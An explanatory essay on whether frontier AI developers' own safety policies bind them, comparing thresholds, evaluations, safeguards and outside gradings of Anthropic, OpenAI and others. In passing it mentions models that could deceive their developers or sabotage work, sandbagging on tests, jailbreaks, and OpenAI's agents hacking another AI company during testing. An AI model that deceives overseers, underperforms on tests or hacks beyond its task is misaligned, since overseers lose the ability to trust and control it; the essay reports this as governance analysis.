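# Can company-level AI safety policies bind frontier developers to technical requirements?

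## What is a company-level AI safety policy, and what would make it binding?

A company-level AI safety policy is a published document in which an AI developer states when one of its models would be too dangerous to train, use or release, and what the company must do before going ahead. The company's own leadership adopts it. Most companies with such a policy are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. The first companies to publish these policies did so voluntarily, which raises the question of whether a rule that a company writes for itself can hold it back when it would rather go ahead.

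These policies deal with severe risks. Anthropic's first policy (2023) defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model and impossible without it. Anthropic left misinformation, bias and privacy to other parts of its work. Two years later, METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies most often covered models that could help someone make a biological weapon, automate cyberattacks, or do AI research at the level of a human expert and so speed up AI development. Some companies also look for models that could copy themselves across servers and earn the money to keep running, or that could deceive their developers. Cohere's policy includes harms short of catastrophe, such as insecure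 code and illegal discrimination.

### Other documents that look similar

Frontier developers publish several kinds of documents about their models. A behaviour specification sets out how the developer's models should act. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is a "constitution" of principles. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values and conceded that its current models do not yet fully reflect it. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the product. A system card, sometimes called a model card, is published with a particular model and describes its abilities, its limits and the tests the company ran.

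A safety policy governs the company's own conduct. If a customer asks a chatbot to write malware and it complies, the customer has broken the usage policy and the model has departed from its behaviour specification, but the company has not necessarily broken its safety policy. It would have broken that policy if, for example, it had promised to test the model's hacking ability before release and had skipped the test.

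The documents do depend on one another. Anthropic's first safety policy committed the company to publishing model cards and enforcing a usage policy, as two of the precautions for its existing models. Outsiders can also read system cards to learn how a company applied its safety policy to a given model.

### From one policy to twelve

The idea of a company-level AI safety policy came from METR, then called ARC Evals. Anthropic adopted the first such policy on 19 September 2023, modelling it loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each "AI Safety Level" paired a degree of dangerous ability with the precautions it required, and Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release if its models' abilities outpaced its precautions. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) listed what a developer should specify: the limits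 beyond which scaling up is unsafe, the protections it relies on, the tests that would give early warning, its response if a model passes the limits, and a way for others to check that it does all this. METR said it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) reported that sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes the commitments as voluntary, but they are fairly demanding as written. Companies must set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and it must be possible to assess whether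 a model has breached them. A company must also, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy the model.

By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories, and the other two were Magic and NVIDIA. The policies have continued to change since then. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's alone, including a full rewrite in February 2026. That rewrite still called the policy a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026).

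### The chain from text to enforcement

A safety policy can stop a company from releasing a model only if several conditions are met. The policy has to name a capability threshold, which is a described level of dangerous ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. An evaluation, meaning a test of what the model can do or tends to do, has to show whether the model has reached that threshold. The company then needs safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk, such as limits on access, filters against misuse, monitoring, or protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who steals them run it). Someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and there has to be some enforcement if that person decides wrongly or if nobody asks. If any of these conditions is poorly met, a company can comply with its policy in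 full and still release the model.

A hypothetical rule such as "We will not release a model that gives serious help with weapons" leaves almost everything that matters undecided, even though it sounds clear.

Whether the rule is binding depends first on its wording. "Release" could mean sale to the public, access for a few chosen partners, or use by the company's own staff (internal deployment). METR's 2023 proposal covered staff use, and would have required a developer that could not stop its model from helping with bioweapons to refrain from deploying it inside the company too. The invented rule does not mention staff use. The verb matters as well. A requirement is a statement specific enough that someone can check whether the company met it. A company can break a promise that it "will not" do something, but xAI's policy, as METR quotes it, describes thresholds and procedures that the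 company "may utilize", so xAI would comply whether or not it used them.

The invented rule's threshold of serious help also doesn't specify who is being helped or what the help is compared with. OpenAI's policy sets the threshold at meaningful help to a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's first policy used search engines and textbooks as its baseline. Improvements in rival models don't make either test easier to pass. A company could instead measure marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what other developers' models already impose. A dangerous model might then pass because an equally dangerous one is already on sale. Anthropic ruled this out in a footnote to its first policy, to avoid what it called a "race to the bottom". The invented rule would permit either kind of comparison.

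No company can run the most direct test of the rule, since that would mean helping someone build a weapon. Evaluators instead use stand-ins, such as expert-written question sets or trials that measure how much a model helps novices. The results depend a lot on how thoroughly evaluators draw out the model's full ability. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for doing this, like letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. Whether a release goes ahead also depends on how the rule treats unclear results. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, while conceding that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. An unclear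 result allows release if the rule only forbids releasing a model that gives serious help, but blocks it if the company must first show that the model does *not* give such help.

Safeguards also make it harder to judge whether a model gives serious help with making a weapon, because the model may know how to make one but refuse to explain. Under the version of OpenAI's policy that METR excerpts, the company will not deploy a model at its "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, so someone has to decide what is sufficient. One way to open that decision to challenge is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has begun to use safety cases. A company that decides which safeguards are sufficient also decides how much it will spend on them. *OpenAI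 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. (In the breach, which occurred in July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents hacked another AI company during testing.)

Someone must be responsible for the decision, but the invented rule doesn't assign it to anyone or cover what happens if the safety staff say no and the chief executive says yes. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It says that an internal Safety Advisory Group may review the resulting determinations and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The invented rule also has no provision for less cautious rivals. METR foresaw this problem from the start and suggested that a cautious developer might sometimes keep scaling if such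 rivals were creating unacceptable risks. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using this exception and that its scaling was no longer safe.

Finally, if the company releases the model anyway, someone has to notice and be able to do something about it. An employee might, and Anthropic has a channel for reporting breaches of its policy, with a ban on retaliation. An external audit might too, by having a party outside the company check whether it followed its policy, whether its safeguards work, or both. Without employee reports or external audits, the public cannot tell whether the company kept a rule or broke it in private.

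The chain can operate, however. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had written the threshold beforehand, and it also ran the tests and judged the results itself. Its finding that Astra had met the threshold brought extra duties.

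### Four kinds of binding force

A policy is binding if it changes what a company does when compliance has drawbacks for the company. Its binding force can be legal, organisational, reputational or technical.

A company's safety policy has legal force when a court or regulator can enforce it. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large frontier developers to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to "comply with" it. This duty to comply requires nothing stricter than what the company wrote. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

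Organisational force comes from people inside the company who can say no. When Anthropic (2023) announced its first policy, it stated that any change would need board approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. An executive could not delete an inconvenient rule alone, though the board still could.

Reputational pressure depends on outsiders who monitor companies and publicize what they find. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published policies, lists the companies that signed the Seoul commitments but had not yet published a framework, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI. Being on that list is embarrassing, but the embarrassment evidently did not make every signatory publish by the deadline.

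Technical force comes from controls built into the systems that people use. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans for multi-party authorisation, under which no single employee could access the model weights without another person's approval. Such a control restrains even employees who have never read the policy or who oppose it. It restrains the company's leadership much less, because they can order engineers to change it. Anthropic also labelled these plans non-binding when it published them.

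### Why the cost of compliance matters

The definition of binding depends on what a company gives up to comply, because compliance that requires no sacrifice is almost no evidence of whether the policy constrained the company. If a company promises not to release a certain kind of model and then doesn't release one, it may have held back because of the promise, because the model wasn't ready, or because nobody wanted to buy it. In the last two cases, a company that ignored its policy would have behaved the same way.

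When complying with a policy requires no sacrifice, a company's compliance is weak evidence that the policy binds it, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose you start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the policy is binding. If a bound company would comply 99% of the time and an unbound one 95% of the time, seeing the company comply should raise your estimate only to about 51%. Suppose instead that complying requires a large sacrifice, and a bound company would do it 90% of the time but an unbound one only 30%. Seeing the company comply should then raise your estimate to 75%, and seeing it break the rule should lower it to about 13%. One such case is therefore stronger evidence than many cases of compliance that required no sacrifice.

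Anthropic's first policy had both kinds of rule. The company told customers on the day of publication that the policy would not alter current uses of its Claude models or disrupt its products. Following the rules for existing models therefore required little change, and was weak evidence that the policy was binding. The same policy described the coming requirements for more dangerous models as "difficult, binding constraints" that would take substantial effort and investment, so compliance with those would be better evidence.

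A year later, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations under the same policy three days after the three-month interval ran out, because its teams wanted more time to draw out the model's abilities. It then changed the interval to six months. Anthropic says the delay produced better evaluations and posed minimal risk, which seems plausible for three days, though one could also read the episode as the company relaxing a rule the first time it was inconvenient. The three-month limit was usefully precise, since it made the missed deadline clear, but the stakes were too low to show much about how the company would treat a rule that blocked a major release.

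A sacrifice by a company shows that its policy is binding only if the policy is the reason for the sacrifice. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its new safety requirements were slowing its releases. Slower releases are a real sacrifice, but OpenAI had tightened those requirements after the July breach, and such an incident gives a company plenty of reasons to slow down, whatever its policy says. Isolating the policy's effect would require knowing what the same company would have done under the same pressures with no policy, which nobody can observe directly.

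A policy can also cost a company money long before it affects any release. A company that expects to cross a threshold next year may start paying for better security now, so that its safeguards are ready in time and nothing has to stop. METR counted this among the main attractions of the idea, since a developer that wants to keep scaling up has to get its protective measures working first. The policy would then have changed the company's behavior without blocking a model, and the evidence would be in the security budget.

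## What do the published policies commit companies to?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all publish safety policies, but their commitments differ. In the table below, the Anthropic column is based on version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. The OpenAI column is based on version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), so it may not match the rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026. The entries for the other three companies come almost entirely from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies. A dash there marks a point missing from the index's company summaries. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

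| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Manipulation and misalignment, among others | Loss of control, among others | No evaluation data on automated AI research |
| Thresholds | Four, mostly in words | "High" and "Critical" | Not measurable, in the institute's view | Not measurable, in the institute's view | Present, but with no link to deployment decisions |
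| What happens when a model crosses one | The company carries out a list of plans; a tougher standard is only a recommendation | No deployment at "High" until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | — | — | No fixed procedure |
| Internal deployment | Risk reports cover some internal models | Covered, including misalignment | Covered | — | — |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, which can overrule the Safety Advisory Group | Unclear who could halt a model without the executives | — | — |
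| Conditions for stopping | Delay in set situations that depend on competitors | Delay until safeguards are sufficient, with room to adjust if a rival is less careful | Weaker pause pledge than before | Weaker pause pledge than before | No fixed procedure |

An ability that triggers new duties at one company may trigger none at another. OpenAI's policy covers cyberattacks, so Astra's hacking ability brought extra duties. Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage, and one for automated research, but none for hacking. Yet according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown security flaws across almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic did delay Mythos, but its current thresholds would not require it to delay another model whose only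 dangerous ability was hacking.

The policies also differ in how they treat internal deployment. Anthropic's regular risk reports cover every publicly deployed model, but they cover an internal model only if the company decides that it could pose much greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets that condition. OpenAI describes a safety review before staff start using a model. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI in July 2026 to evaluate the risks before broad internal use "rather than after", which suggests that its reviewers had seen OpenAI evaluate risks after such use began.

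### What happens after Anthropic crosses a threshold

Anthropic defines its threshold for automated research more exactly than its other three, and has already announced meeting it. The threshold is met either when Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or when the company can "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal pace. The normal pace means both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.

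Anthropic gives an example of doubling the pace of progress. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the overall gain is ninefold. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so at double the pace a single year would bring the same gain. This is a much higher bar than doubling each researcher's output, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, caused a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

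On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met this threshold. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), based the decision on the company's expectations for future models and the general pace of its research, not on its observations of current models. The words "or expect" in the policy allowed this. They are useful in a safety policy, since by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. However, they also make the decision harder for outsiders to check, because it depends on the company's private forecasts.

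Now that Anthropic has met the threshold, it plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems, which it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of Claude's tendencies. Its own staff should become better than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programs combined at finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The company must report on all of this, with a review by at least one outside expert.

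None of these plans requires Anthropic to stop anything. The policy lists a tougher standard in a separate column, as a recommendation for the whole industry. Under that standard, a developer should make a strong argument that neither a team backed by a leading state nor the developer's own employees, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to meeting this standard alone. It originally pledged to pause, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, but now promises only to delay in certain situations that depend on competitors.

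It isn't clear whether those promises apply yet. The first takes effect when Anthropic has developed a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research, or will imminently do so, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic says it does not consider this model to have met the threshold, though it calls its assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both documents can be right, because the system card covers a single model and the filing covers the company's research as a whole. The filing doesn't identify the future models Anthropic has in mind or say when to expect them, so outsiders can't tell whether a highly capable model is imminent.

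Anthropic has since adopted a restriction that its July policy does not contain. In a blog post on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, and he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic could drop the restriction without breaching the July policy.

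### How strong is the wording?

Commitments in these policies come in roughly four strengths. A firm commitment states what the company will do. A weaker one says only that the company will try, using verbs such as "aim" or "strive". A recommendation describes what developers in general should do, and the weakest wording leaves the company free to choose. The six phrases below cover all four strengths. Each comes with an assessment of whether someone outside the company could show that the company had broken the commitment.

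| Phrase | Company | Strength | Could an outsider find a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Anthropic | Firm | Yes, from the publication dates |
| Risks "sufficiently minimized" before deployment at "High" | OpenAI | Firm, with a vague standard | Only by disputing OpenAI's judgment |
| "will strive to avoid" lowering goals simply because it cannot meet them | Anthropic | Effort | An outsider can see a lower goal, but not how hard the company tried |
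| "should make a strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely | Anthropic | Recommendation | No |
| "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Reserved discretion | No |
| "may utilize" the thresholds and procedures described | xAI | Reserved discretion | No |

The first phrase is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a report has appeared. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026 and another, *Risk Report* (2026), in August, so the next is due by February 2027.

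A firm verb is much less useful when the standard after it is vague. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimise a risk. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the new version for covering misalignment during internal deployment, but objected that its sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This seems right from an outsider's perspective. If OpenAI releases a model and a critic believes the remaining risk is too high, the two can argue indefinitely, because the policy doesn't give a number or a test that would settle the matter.

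OpenAI can adjust its requirements only if the change does not increase the overall level of risk, according to The Decoder. OpenAI also promised to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly. An outsider could not object to an adjustment as such, but could show a breach if OpenAI made one in secret and an employee later revealed it.

Some promises are exact, but only insiders can check them. Anthropic promises to show the unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees. (Until July 2026, it promised to show it to all staff with regular clearance.) Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of "determining" that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed publicly. The 30 days begin when the company makes that determination, which could be long after its staff began using the model.

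Anthropic makes firmer commitments about procedure than about whether its models will be safe. It commits to publishing reports, keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer in post, briefing its trustees and commissioning a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures. But on sabotage, for example, it expects to keep meeting its recommended standard but "cannot make guarantees".

Anthropic found its earlier lists of required controls too rigid, and now prefers to specify what a developer must argue for. It reasonably argues that the technology is changing too quickly for anyone to specify in advance which tests will reveal a future danger or which safeguards will contain it. Anthropic concedes that the main drawback is that developers may disagree widely about what a good argument looks like, and it would prefer third parties to judge the arguments. Until that happens, the company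 that benefits from a release also decides whether its own argument for safety is strong enough.

A non-binding goal with a date and a point of comparison is easier to check than OpenAI's firm promise to reduce risks sufficiently. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that the company says are not hard commitments. One of them, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027 that was at least as good as the combined efforts of its bug-bounty participants. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

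### How outside graders score the policies

A few phrases sorted by hand show how the wording works, but they are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) is more systematic. It scores twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria, 780 scores in all. For each score it gives the supporting passage, the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so that others can check the judgments. It adapts its criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

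The proposed ideal policy starts with a risk tolerance, the greatest risk the company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. The company then chooses a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard for its safeguards, and links them with an "if-then" rule. If a model's test results reach a certain level, the safeguards must reach a corresponding level, and if they can't, the company pauses. An outsider who knew the test results could then predict what the company was supposed to do.

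Anthropic came closest to the ideal, scoring 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers not yet identified.

A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion in the study would score 54%, three times the median. Reaching that score wouldn't require any new methods, because at least one company has already written each of these practices into its policy. The room for improvement is largest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where such a company would score 75% against a median of 20%. In analysing and evaluating risk, it would score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from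 other industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI may still be in development.

The AI industry's youth may explain the low scores, but it doesn't make the policies adequate. Aviation built up its standards over decades of accidents, so holding a young industry to them could seem unfair. The paper accepts that low scores may be natural at this stage, but argues that AI companies may not get the chance to learn in the same way, since some of the possible harms are irreversible.

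A bigger limitation is that the study scores what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. A careless company with a long policy could score higher than a careful one with a short policy. The scores are also getting old. Anthropic's 34% is for a version of its policy that predates the full rewrite of February 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent and broader. It uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, and seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The institute concluded that companies are publishing fuller policies, but that these have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

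The institute campaigns on AI risk, so it isn't a neutral grader. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organised, and another is whether the company took part in the index's survey. But both indicators are in the information-sharing area, so they affect the overall grades more than the grades for safety frameworks.

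The lowest grades for safety frameworks deserve some caution. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- without having published a policy, and the institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. xAI published a policy and received a D. The reviewers evidently thought xAI's policy was worth very little more than no policy, because its thresholds don't lead to any decision.

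Both assessments rank Anthropic first, rate the field as weak overall, and criticize thresholds that nobody can measure. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the index grades safety frameworks under the same four headings that Stelling and colleagues use, from identifying risks to governing them. Graders with similar ideas of a good policy tend to find the same faults. Still, readers can easily confirm the criticism of the thresholds by reading the policies, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify its tests in advance.

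### Commitments outside the policies

Companies also make promises about severe risks outside their safety policies. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate compliance frameworks. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, a promise about internal models could appear in the safety policy but not in the document written for regulators.

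On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". He said he would name someone to oversee it. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

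Auditors and board committees would help, since seven of the twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored zero on internal audit. But if auditors check a company only against its own policy, vague wording in that policy will limit what they can find.

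## How does a policy become a technical requirement and a test?

Nobody can test a model for "serious help" with a weapon until someone has decided what counts as help and how to measure it. A frontier developer's staff turn the policy into a decision in roughly eight steps, each of which involves a judgment that the policy doesn't settle. They write a threat model of who might cause the harm and how, and set a capability threshold. They choose a measurable proxy for the dangerous ability, then try to draw out everything the model can do. They leave a safety margin for mistakes and later progress. Finally, they set a standard for the safeguards, test the safeguards against it, and decide whether to go ahead.

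### From a weapons threat to a decision

Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons is a good example of all eight steps because the company has acted on it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force when the company activated stronger protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), in May 2025. The threshold, CBRN-3, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached it if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them.

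Anthropic's threat model had to combine an actor, a route to the attack, the obstacles a model might remove, and the resulting harm. Anthropic also had to make a "compelling case" that it had missed no combination carrying substantial risk. Nobody can prove that a list of dangers is complete, so staff must judge when to stop looking. They must also judge which obstacle matters most. If amateurs fail mainly because they lack laboratory skill, a test of book knowledge will exaggerate the danger from a model that passes it.

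OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds for an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that this covers only specific, named dangers that someone can measure. OpenAI also lists abilities it is still studying, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, but these have no High or Critical thresholds.

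Setting the threshold means deciding how much help is "significant". Anthropic has made this more precise for its separate threshold on novel weapons. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model met that threshold if it could significantly help actors such as expert-backed teams to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the current *Version 3.4* (2026), a model meets it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit, and the harm need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. Testers can at least compare a model with a specialist, whereas "significantly help" gave them no point of comparison.

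The next step is a proxy, which is usually much narrower than the threshold. For biology, OpenAI divided the making of a weapon into five stages, from the first idea to release, and had experts write questions on topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work. It first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may be dangerous. It can follow these with slower checks, including laboratory studies and attacks by human experts. Staff still have to judge what test score corresponds to real help in a laboratory.

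OpenAI has proposed basing industry-wide capability limits partly on perplexity, a general proxy for capability that measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies' perplexity scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculated its published scores on its own internal code, which outsiders cannot check, so a single number is not enough to make a requirement verifiable.

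A low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Anthropic's 2025 policy told staff to assume that attackers might steal the model or get around its safeguards, and so to test versions without safety training. They also had to consider the tools, extra training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. The policy let them decide how long to keep trying and how many resources to assume the attacker had. OpenAI treats the result of any one attempt as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", which is sensible but doesn't show how far the true ability might exceed the measured score.

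The safety margin has to cover that gap, as well as whatever outsiders learn to do with the model after its release. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in techniques available to a moderately resourced group. It made only informal forecasts of such advances. It tested again after six months of accumulated improvements, or when a model's "effective compute", which counts both computing power and better algorithms, had grown fourfold. If a model fell "just below" a threshold, a term with no numerical definition, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

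ASL-3 then set two standards for the safeguards. The deployment standard required that people with realistic resources be "highly unlikely" to consistently get dangerous help from the model. The security standard required protection against theft of the model's weights by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and some Anthropic employees. It did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, or about ten non-state groups with similar resources. Anthropic expected security and related work to require 5–10% of its employees.

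Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month it activated ASL-3. From 14 May 2025 the standard excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, meaning employees who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argues that a biological attack is more likely to follow from a jailbreak that works for many users than from a theft by one of a few employees. This argument is reasonable for biological risk, but it is awkward that the company made the standard easier to meet just before having to meet it.

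Anthropic tests the safeguards by hiring or assigning people to attack them, which it calls red-teaming. It deliberately did not specify the number of hours, the attackers' level of access or a pass mark. It argued that the right pass mark depends on how quickly the company can spot and repair a successful attack. A weakness open for an hour is indeed less dangerous than one open for a month, but with a pass mark that varies this way, two companies could get the same result from the same red-teaming exercise and reach opposite conclusions about their safeguards.

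### Acting without proof

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. The 2025 policy required them to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless they could show that it was safely below it. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a "substantial period" in which it might be unable to rule out a danger, even though it had not shown that the danger existed.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for its new model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached CBRN-3, though it did not claim to have proved this. A policy that required proof would have allowed Anthropic to release the model under the older protections.

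The protections that followed included classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic also let trusted users bypass some of these classifiers under access controls, paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, and tightened the security of its model weights. It now promises to keep measures at least as robust as these, although the details may change.

If the safeguards had not been ready, Anthropic could have used interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as answering questions on a dangerous subject with a weaker model. If it could not do that, the 2025 policy required it to withdraw the model until it met the deployment standard. If security fell short, the last resort was to delete the model's weights, and Anthropic could not train an equally capable model until it met the security standard. These consequences applied when Anthropic could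 not give the required assurance, even if no disaster had occurred.

The activation is good evidence that a judgment-based policy can lead a company to act early, but weaker evidence that the policy *forced* Anthropic to do so. No test score required Anthropic to act, so less careful leaders could have read the same results and declared that the threshold was still far off. An outsider would have struggled to show that they had broken the rule.

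### A threshold that keeps changing

Anthropic has found automated research even harder to define. The company introduced a threshold in October 2024, split it into two in March 2025, and revised the wording three times in 2026. The main versions differ in what they measure and what they compare it with.

| Version | What a model, or AI progress, has to reach |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Lower level: fully automate an entry-level, remote-only researcher's work at Anthropic. Higher level: dramatically accelerate effective scaling |
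| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or the pace of progress doubles for reasons plausibly linked to automation |

The 2025 wording came with a usable proxy. Anthropic considered both levels ruled out if a model could not yet do a wide range of software engineering tasks lasting two to eight hours. An outsider with access to the model could run a similar test. Passing the test did not show that a model had reached either level, because a model that can do a day's programming may still be far from replacing a researcher. But Anthropic then had to begin testing for the actual thresholds.

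Version 3.0 replaced both levels with a single trigger. The trigger had a fixed baseline, the pace of AI progress from 2018 to 2024, which outsiders could at least try to estimate. But Anthropic's staff had to determine what a model "could" do to the pace of future research, which they could hardly measure in advance. The new version also had no equivalent of the entry-level researcher. Anthropic said it might be "sensible" to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, and repeated this in version 3.4 without adding any.

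In April 2026, version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy changed how the company would judge whether a model met the threshold. Anthropic describes most of that update as clarification, but acknowledges "some substantive changes" to make the threshold fit its intentions better. Version 3.4 then addressed a case that had come up in discussion, in which AI tools make research much faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress stays level or slows down.

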